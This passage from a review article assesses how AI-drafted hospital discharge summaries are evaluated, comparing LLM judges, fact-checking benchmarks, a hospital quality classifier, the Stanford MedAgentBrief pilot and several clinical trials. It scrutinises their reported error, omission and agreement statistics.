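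Each method also depends on where its facts come from. In MedFactEval, the key facts come from the doctor's discharge summary, so a pending test that the doctor forgot is unlikely to be among them. The doctor may also have known a key fact that is not in the notes. FairSumEval addresses this problem by checking reference facts against the source. VeriFact treats the whole record as true, including old errors that doctors have copied forward.

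Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. One sentence listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of various conditions. The software turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eye. Grolleau and colleagues also cite a result from *FactEHR*, in which some language models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Two teams using different models could therefore report different support rates for the same summary.

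### Agreement on single facts

For MedFactEval, seven physicians judged 60 summaries of 30 Stanford patients, half by a system using GPT-4o and half by one using DeepSeek-R1. For VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from the hospital courses of 100 patients, with three clinicians per statement. (The final release, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070.) The VeriFact figures below are for model-written hospital courses:

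| | Grader's agreement with clinicians' majority | Agreement among clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| MedFactEval, GPT-4o summaries | kappa 0.81 | kappa 0.67 |
| MedFactEval, DeepSeek-R1 summaries | kappa 0.75 | kappa about 0.73 |
| VeriFact, sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| VeriFact, single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Grolleau and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other six, which is a fair test of whether the jury could stand in for one physician. They conclude that the jury is no more than 10 points of kappa worse than a physician. The evidence for this is good for the GPT-4o summaries. For the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, the jury was 2 points better, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points worse to 15 points better. That interval is inconsistent with the reported p-value of less than 0.001. A rough calculation from the interval gives a p-value of about 0.04.

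Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but their comparison favours VeriFact. They measured VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' majority label, but measured the clinicians' agreement with one another. A majority label is easier to match because it is more stable than one person's opinion. If every disagreement was one clinician against two, the clinicians matched the majority about 94% of the time for single claims and 92% for sentences. VeriFact did worse than that on claims and about the same on sentences. This calculation slightly favours the clinicians because their own votes count towards the majority.

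The overall percentages also depend heavily on statements that are easy to judge. Where at least one clinician had labelled a claim from a model's text "Not Supported", agreement fell to 34.0%. If one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), so a figure of 34.0% means that the three rarely all chose "Not Supported". As in *CARE*, clinicians had trouble agreeing on which statements were errors, which makes a judge's performance on errors hard to measure.

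### MedHELM's jury, ROUGE-L and BERTScore

Not every jury clearly outperforms the older metrics. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, compared nine models on 35 medical benchmarks and used a jury of three language models to score the 13 that required free text. They checked the jury against clinicians on 31 consultation notes from ACI-Bench and 25 answers to medical questions from MEDIQA-QA. These are ICCs, after a correction for how strict each rater was:

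| | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 texts | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Consultation notes | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Answers to questions | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The data are too limited to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the first row, that the jury reflects clinicians' judgement better than the older metrics do. The jury's confidence interval for all 56 texts (0.10 to 0.69) almost entirely overlaps BERTScore's (0.05 to 0.67). On the consultation notes, the task closest to clinical summaries, ROUGE-L had the highest ICC of the three automatic methods, although all three intervals start at zero.

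These results make small differences in MedHELM's scores hard to interpret. The nine models averaged between 0.74 and 0.85 for writing clinical notes, and a jury with an ICC of about 0.3 on such notes may be unable to rank models that close together. The results do not show that ROUGE-L is a good metric for notes.

### A classifier for 107,000 discharge summaries

A hospital may only need to know whether its discharge summaries are improving. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, published in April, trained models for this purpose at Salford Royal Hospital in England. Between 2017 and 2021, clinicians there had graded 1,876 discharge summaries, about 47 a month, at more than eight minutes each. The researchers used 80% of them to train versions of Llama 4 to recognise text that clinicians had graded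 "perfect", and kept 10% for testing:

| Section of the discharge summary | Graded "perfect" by clinicians | Model's accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions for GP | 69.5% | 93.2% | 0.962 |
| Medication changes | 90.3% | 85.4% | 0.672 |
| Advice for patients and carers | 59.7% | 91.7% | 0.954 |

AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen perfect section higher than a randomly chosen imperfect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results are good for two sections and poor for medication changes, where an error can do the most harm. Labelling every medication section "perfect" would be correct 90.3% of the time, more often than the model was.

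The figures for medication changes also conflict. Hudson and colleagues give a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 73.0% for that section. Those values imply an AUROC of at least 0.71 and, with 90.3% of sections perfect, an accuracy of about 95%. Some of the numbers must be wrong or come from a different mix of cases.

The researchers ran the models on 107,000 discharge summaries, which took about 14 minutes. With 47 summaries a month and a true rate of 70%, chance alone can move the monthly figure by about 13 percentage points either way. With 1,000 summaries a month, the margin is about 3 points. An apparent dip in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared in the larger sample.

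Hudson and colleagues argue that monitoring trends does not require perfect accuracy. Their results for the GP section support this. At the published sensitivity and specificity, a real improvement of 10 points would be measured as about 8.5 points, which is enough to tell whether a training programme for doctors is working. But the model is given only the text of the discharge summary, so it cannot be used to check whether the doctor listed the right drugs. More than twenty clinicians did the original grading, and nobody measured how well they agreed.

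### Predicting a diagnosis from the summary

In *DistillNote*, Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025) test summaries by using them for a clinical task. They took 64,734 notes from MIMIC-IV, cut them down to what doctors knew at admission, and had three language models summarise them at three lengths. They then trained models to predict heart failure from either the full notes or the summaries. If predictions from the summaries are nearly as good, the summaries have kept most of the information relevant to that diagnosis.

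| | Average length in words | AUROC, average of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary summary | 262 | 0.93 |
| Summary in four sections | 195 | 0.92 |
| Shortest summary | 87 | 0.90 |

The shortest summaries were about a fifth of the original length but lost little predictive value. (The abstract describes them as about 20 times smaller, which doesn't match the word counts.) They were still the least useful for prediction, but an LLM judge rated them best at avoiding fabrications, which shows that a short summary can be faithful but less complete.

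The method needs no reference text or clinicians' ratings, but it covers only one diagnosis. A few words about an earlier heart problem or a diuretic may be enough to predict heart failure, so a summary could keep those words and omit a penicillin allergy without affecting the AUROC. Boll and colleagues suggest using the method for other predictions too. That would help, but a hospital could not train a separate model for every fact that might matter.

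### Whether a judge can replace clinicians

A judge can agree with clinicians on almost every summary and still miss many of the dangerous errors, because such errors are rare. Suppose clinicians find a dangerous error in 20 of 1,000 summaries. A judge that misses half of these 20 but grades every other summary as the clinicians do still agrees with them 99% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (November 2026), Pakull, Warmer and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by having six open models judge German texts that experts at a university hospital had already evaluated. The texts included summaries of reports, nursing summaries, discharge summaries and letters to cancer patients. In the letters, the judges found between 13% and 90% of the potentially harmful errors, depending on the model and prompt.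 The judge that found 90% also raised many false alarms, and because the test included so few errors, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

On the rating tasks, the best-matched judge gave a different score from the expert panel in 57.2% of cases. Some disagreement is expected, because individual experts also differ from their panel's median. On the nursing summaries, most judges came about as close to the median as the human benchmark. It is more worrying that the best-matched judge tended to score texts too high for accuracy and too low for thoroughness, so its ratings would make a model look more faithful than the experts thought it was.

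The judges also favoured text written by language models. Across all comparisons of discharge summaries, experts preferred the doctor's version 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4%, with the rest tied. The judge that best matched the experts chose the model's version 33.7% of the time, partly because it never declared a tie. But when Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts, every judge that changed its verdict did so more often in the model's favour. One of the judges had written the summaries itself, yet others favoured them more strongly. The judges therefore seem to favour the general style of model-written text rather than their own output in particular.

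Croxford and colleagues found no such problem. Their judges agreed with physicians about equally well whichever model had written the summary, and GPT-4o scored its own summaries lower than Mixtral, another judge, did. But Mixtral gave generous scores to every model's summaries, so this comparison does not prove that GPT-4o did not favour its own. Language models also wrote all the summaries in the study, so it could not have revealed a preference for models' summaries over doctors'.

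Prompts affect judges in ways that are hard to predict. In Pakull and colleagues' study, detailed rules for each criterion made every model's ratings less accurate, although the researchers had expected them to help. Adding examples raised one model's detection of errors by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8. In Croxford's study, o3-mini did best with five examples, but *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, reports that examples made GPT-4o a worse judge. Reversing the order of two discharge summaries changed between 17% and 34% of verdicts. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a hospital that changes either should test the judge again.

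Language-model judges have been tested least on detecting omissions in summaries of long records. The PDSQI-9 judge read three to five notes per patient, MedFactEval covers only three facts per stay, and VeriFact does not check for omissions. None of these studies shows that a judge can search the notes from a long hospital stay and find an important fact that it was not given in a list.

MedFactEval's results suggest that judges do better when the question is narrow and the criteria are explicit. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a similar result for answers to patients' questions about surgery, where a judge matched physicians' classifications 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. The German study covered only open models, which hospitals can run without sending records to an outside company, so the strongest commercial models may do better than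 the judges it tested. Pakull and colleagues still see a role for judges in ranking versions of a model, provided their biases are known, and in choosing which drafts clinicians should check first. If a judge in the second role passes a dangerous draft, clinicians may give that draft less attention than they would have without the judge.

Showing that this is safe would take a much larger test. If a judge catches all of 30 dangerous errors, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. It would have to catch all of about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%. At UCSF, 100 model-written texts contained six errors with a harm score of 4 or more, so physicians would have to review about 5,000 texts to collect 300 such errors. Planting errors, as the Suki AI researchers did, is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a model makes on its own.

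## Hospital-course drafts in daily use

Most of the clinicians in the studies so far graded texts after the patient had gone home, and nobody's care depended on their grades. In daily use, the treating doctor corrects the draft first, so only the errors that the doctor misses reach the next clinician. Studies of drafts in daily use can show whether doctors want the drafts, which errors doctors catch and whether the remaining errors matter.

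The most detailed account is from Stanford. The team there that developed MedFactEval, the key-fact method described above, also built MedAgentBrief, a system that writes hospital courses.

### How MedAgentBrief writes a draft

Grolleau and colleagues designed the system to work with any language model. It has three steps:

1. The model writes a first version from only two documents, the admission note and the last progress note.
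2. It reads the other progress notes in date order. It adds the important information from each one to the draft, with a tag on every new statement that identifies the note.
3. It checks the draft for unsupported statements and corrects them. Software then turns the tags into citations that link to the notes.

Starting with the first and last notes should help, because the model then has the outcome of the stay before it reads about suspicions that later tests ruled out. On 30 past admissions, GPT-4o's drafts included 65% of the key facts with this method and 48% when it received all the notes in a single prompt. The other models all improved too, but the method was slower and cost more.

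The citations make it easier to check what a draft states, but they don't help readers find omissions, because a missing fact has no citation. A statement can also be out of date even when its citation to an early note is correct.

### The ten-week pilot

MedAgentBrief went into use on 1 August 2025 in a 24-bed unit that Stanford's hospitalists run at Sequoia Hospital in California. The pilot lasted until 11 October, and *JAMA Network Open* published the results in May 2026. Every night the system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft hospital courses for the unit's patients. In the morning the 11 physicians received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the researchers were surprised by how readily the physicians took to the tool.

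The unit discharged 384 patients during the pilot, and the system wrote 1,274 drafts, about three per patient. Physicians used text from the drafts in 219 discharge summaries (57%). They also gave feedback on 100 drafts, including how much harm each could have done if nobody had edited it:

| Physicians' feedback | Drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Potential for mild harm | 11 |
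| Likely to cause moderate harm | 1 |
| Potential for severe harm | 0 |
| Contains an omission | 25 |
| Contains an inaccuracy | 20 |
| Contains a fabrication | 2 |

Stanford University reports 21 cases of mild harm, but the ratings add up to 100 only if the number is 11. In nine of those 11 cases, the physician thought the harm was unlikely. A sample of 100 is small for rare events, and even with no severe cases in it, the true rate of severe harm could be around 3%.

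*AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) reports several causes of omissions. Some events happened after the system wrote the overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes. In other cases, the model had the information but did not identify it as important. A better model would help only with this last cause. To address the first two, the hospital would have to run the system again on the day of discharge and give it the missing results.

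### What a treating physician can judge

The one draft rated moderately harmful shows why the choice of rater matters. It correctly stated that the patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it did not mention that the nine-day treatment was already complete or that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A general practitioner could have concluded that the patient was still being treated and stopped the tablets once the infection seemed to have cleared. The treating physician knew what the tablets were for and saw the problem, but two independent investigators reviewed the case and decided that the draft posed no risk.

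The investigators may have been right, since the patient would have received the same tablets either way. But the treating physician could tell whether the text gave the right impression of the stay, which is hard to judge from the notes alone. The pilot's physicians also complained that some drafts understated the doubt between competing diagnoses. An outside rater could notice this only if the notes recorded the doubt. A treating physician is also less likely to mistake a fact from the bedside for a fabrication, as raters may have done at UCSF.

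A doctor who knows why a drug was stopped, though, may not notice that the draft omits the reason. The general practitioner would notice, but the pilot's ratings came from the hospital's own physicians.

Treating physicians do not always know the patient well. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the pilot's researchers, found the drafts most useful for complicated patients she had met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but important for the primary care team. In such cases the doctor depends on the draft for information and is less able to notice what it leaves out.

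### What the feedback may hide

The physicians chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but on only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). If they rejected some drafts for poor quality, poor drafts are underrepresented in the feedback.

Suppose, for illustration, that 8 of the 88 used drafts and 4 of the 12 unused ones had some potential for harm, which matches the reported total of 12. Weighting the two groups by their real share of discharges would raise the estimate from 12% to about 20%. The bias could also be small, because a physician who has already written the summary may ignore a good draft.

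Another reason the 25% figure for omissions is probably too low is that physicians reported what they happened to notice, without a list to check. When Lin and colleagues gave two clinicians such a list for hospital courses by the same model, both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 texts (96%). The studies differ in other ways, but the gap is so large that the way of asking probably explains much of it.

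The pilot's researchers looked at the omissions physicians described in their comments. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers' three main categories: plans for stable chronic conditions, diagnostic uncertainty, and details that the draft mentioned but did not emphasise enough. The researchers write that these gaps "did not alter immediate management decisions".

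That is reassuring about the patient's last day in hospital, but a discharge summary is mainly meant to guide care afterwards. In the English general practices described at the start, missed requests caused harm after discharge. To find out whether omissions change care, researchers would have to follow patients for weeks and check whether someone acted on each pending test and change of medication.

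### Time and burnout

The hospital's record system logged how long physicians spent in each discharge summary. Among the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, median time per summary fell for five, by up to 2.9 minutes, and rose for two, by up to 1.5 minutes. The largest drop, from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). TechTarget calls 2.9 minutes the average saving, but it seems to be the largest saving for any one physician.

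The physicians believed they had saved far more. About two-thirds thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than the 10.7 minutes the log recorded before the pilot. They may have been wrong, since correcting a text can feel easier than writing one. But the log may also have missed part of the work. Liang estimates that a discharge summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes, which would make sense if she includes reading the notes beforehand. The log covers only time spent in the summary, so it would miss any time saved on that reading. It would also miss time spent reading the emailed draft, which would reduce the saving.

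Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (p = 0.03), where 1.33 is the usual threshold for significant burnout. This is the pilot's most encouraging result, but only ten physicians completed both surveys, and two of them got worse. There was no comparison group, so a lighter workload or a summer holiday could also explain the drop. Mental effort scores fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

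A South Korean hospital recorded a clearer gain in speed on shorter texts. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, manually and by editing a model's drafts. Editing reduced the median time from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the edited notes scored higher than the manually written ones for completeness (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20). But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the physicians seem to have removed some content that the raters considered useful.

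### Errors that doctors catch and errors they miss

To measure how well doctors correct a model's errors, researchers must compare the draft with the final document. Researchers did this in a randomised trial at a children's emergency department and posted the results as a preprint in October 2026. They assigned each of 153 children to a discharge document that staff either assembled from standard templates or edited from a language model's draft. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 59 with template documents and 58 with edited drafts.

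Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, gives the results. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but their success depended on the kind of error:

| Error in the model's draft | Number | Corrected by clinicians | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations.

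A wrongly expanded abbreviation is an inaccuracy that can look entirely normal, whereas a doctor who has just examined the child may well find a fabrication, or unsupported addition, odd. For example, "MS" can stand for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nerves. If the model picks the wrong one, the draft contains a correctly spelled diagnosis in a sensible sentence, and a doctor who reads quickly may see the meaning they expect. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of error when it turned the German code "n3" in psychiatric notes into a dosage.

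None of the 117 final documents had a discrepancy that reviewers considered seriously consequential. Only 58 of them were in the model's group, so the true rate there could still be about 5%. The main outcome, how well families understood the child's record at follow-up, was almost identical in the two groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The trial did not track the children's long-term health.

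The NYU comparison raised the possibility that residents trusted the model's text too readily. The emergency trial is better evidence, because it counted the model's errors that remained after editing. Clinicians changed 83% of the drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations in place, so a high editing rate is not evidence of safety.

### A record-integrated tool at Mount Sinai

Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, evaluated a summary tool built into its record system, Epic. The preprint, by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, covers 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers built an automatic detector that splits each summary into single facts and looks for fabrications. They developed it on 30 summaries and checked it against physicians on five more. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452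 facts in the remaining 671 summaries.

That is about seven flagged facts per summary, whereas Stanford's physicians reported fabrications in only two drafts out of 100. The tools are different, the detector's "hallucinations" may include inaccuracies, and the two studies looked for errors in very different ways. The detector examined about 60 facts per summary, one at a time, while a busy physician filling in a form reports whatever stood out. Therapists in *TN-Eval* likewise found many more errors when they checked sentence by sentence than their overall scores suggested.

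The detector's figure is uncertain too. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts, which leaves nine disagreements. An error rate of 3% matters when only about 12% of facts are flagged. The true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all were missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector performs across seven hospitals.

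The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, and many old ones have no bearing on the current stay, so Yesil Science goes too far in calling this cherry-picking. The figure would be alarming if the unused notes contained important facts that appeared nowhere else, but the percentage doesn't show whether they did.

The tool's inconsistency offers the clearest lesson for benchmarks. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. A benchmark that grades one summary per patient therefore tests only one of many that the doctor might have received. Clinicians seemed aware of the tool's limits. In a survey, 97.8% found it easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

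### Retrospective studies in London and at Stony Brook

Two other studies from autumn 2026 favour the models more strongly, but both used past admissions, so no doctor sent out the drafts.

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a structured prompt that researchers at Imperial College London developed on 43 hospital stays and tested on nine. A later study covered 1,294 stays at five hospitals, using drafts by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for half of them and the clinicians' original summaries for the rest. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries judged the texts without knowing whether the model or a clinician had written them. Imperial's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that they would have signed off 92% of the model's summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the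 clinicians'.

The doctors also scored how much harm missing or incorrect information could do. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, gives the share of texts with a score of 3 or more:

| Part of the summary | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Requested actions and plans after discharge | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The model did better on both, but its own figures are not low. Only 8% of its summaries needed more than minor changes. Even if all of those had high harm scores, another 18% had high scores and needed only minor changes. This is possible because a small edit, such as adding a missing drug, can prevent serious harm. A doctor's willingness to sign a draft is therefore a poor measure of how safe the draft is before editing.

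The result is the opposite of the UCSF comparison, where physicians made fewer errors than a larger model. One likely reason is that the London clinicians wrote worse summaries, since the raters wanted substantial changes to 30% of them. How well a model compares with doctors depends a lot on which doctors wrote the summaries. The London patients were also fairly young (median age 46) and stayed for a median of only three days.

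Researchers at Stony Brook University tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on much harder cases, 60 internal medicine stays of 7 to 21 days. Spangler (2026) reports in *Newsday* that physicians preferred the model's summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them than in the doctors' summaries. At UCSF, GPT-4 Turbo had made twice as many omissions as the physicians, so newer models may have improved most on omissions, the kind of error that was hardest to fix.

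Yet the Stony Brook reviewers found no significant difference in potential harm, though a sample of 60 may be too small to show one. At the UCSF rate of six serious errors per 100 model texts, 60 texts would contain about four, and a drop to two would be hard to distinguish from chance. The 95% preference is therefore strong evidence that the summaries are easier to use, but only weak evidence that they are safer.

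### Offline scores and performance in use

None of the reported results compares a draft's offline score with what a doctor later did with that draft, so there is no good evidence that any offline score predicts performance in use. Grolleau and colleagues had planned to run MedFactEval during the Stanford pilot, but the pilot's outcomes were harm ratings, reported errors, use, time and burnout.

A rough calculation suggests that MedFactEval would have given a less favourable picture. If each of three key facts has a 65% chance of appearing in a draft, as with GPT-4o, and the three are independent, only 27% of drafts will include all of them. In the pilot, 75% of reviewed drafts had no reported omission, and matching that would require a probability of about 91% for each fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the stronger models in the offline test and may have come closer to this than GPT-4o, but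 the physicians may also have missed facts that MedFactEval would have checked.

Offline studies correctly predicted which errors would be most common. Omissions outnumbered fabrications at UCSF and in *CARE*, and again in the pilot. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave 147 sets of comments on summaries in their own record system also reported missing or confusing information more often than fabrications.

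The emergency trial suggests how to build a more useful score. The model made 22 errors of each kind, so a faithfulness metric that counts errors equally would treat the two kinds as equally important. After editing, four additions and 16 wrong abbreviations remained. A score meant to predict the quality of the final document should therefore weight each kind of error by how often doctors miss it:

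expected errors after editing = Σ (errors of each kind × share that doctors miss)

For the emergency drafts, this gives 22 × 4/22 + 22 × 16/22 = 20. The sum would also need a weight for harm and a term for omissions, which doctors may miss more often than any other kind of error.

A hospital can estimate these shares only if it keeps the unedited drafts and has someone compare them with the final documents. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changes its software, which can happen quickly. Stanford kept MedAgentBrief in use for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 in favour of a similar tool from its record-system supplier. The pilot's results do not apply to that tool, and Grolleau's team now plans to develop a way to evaluate suppliers' products.
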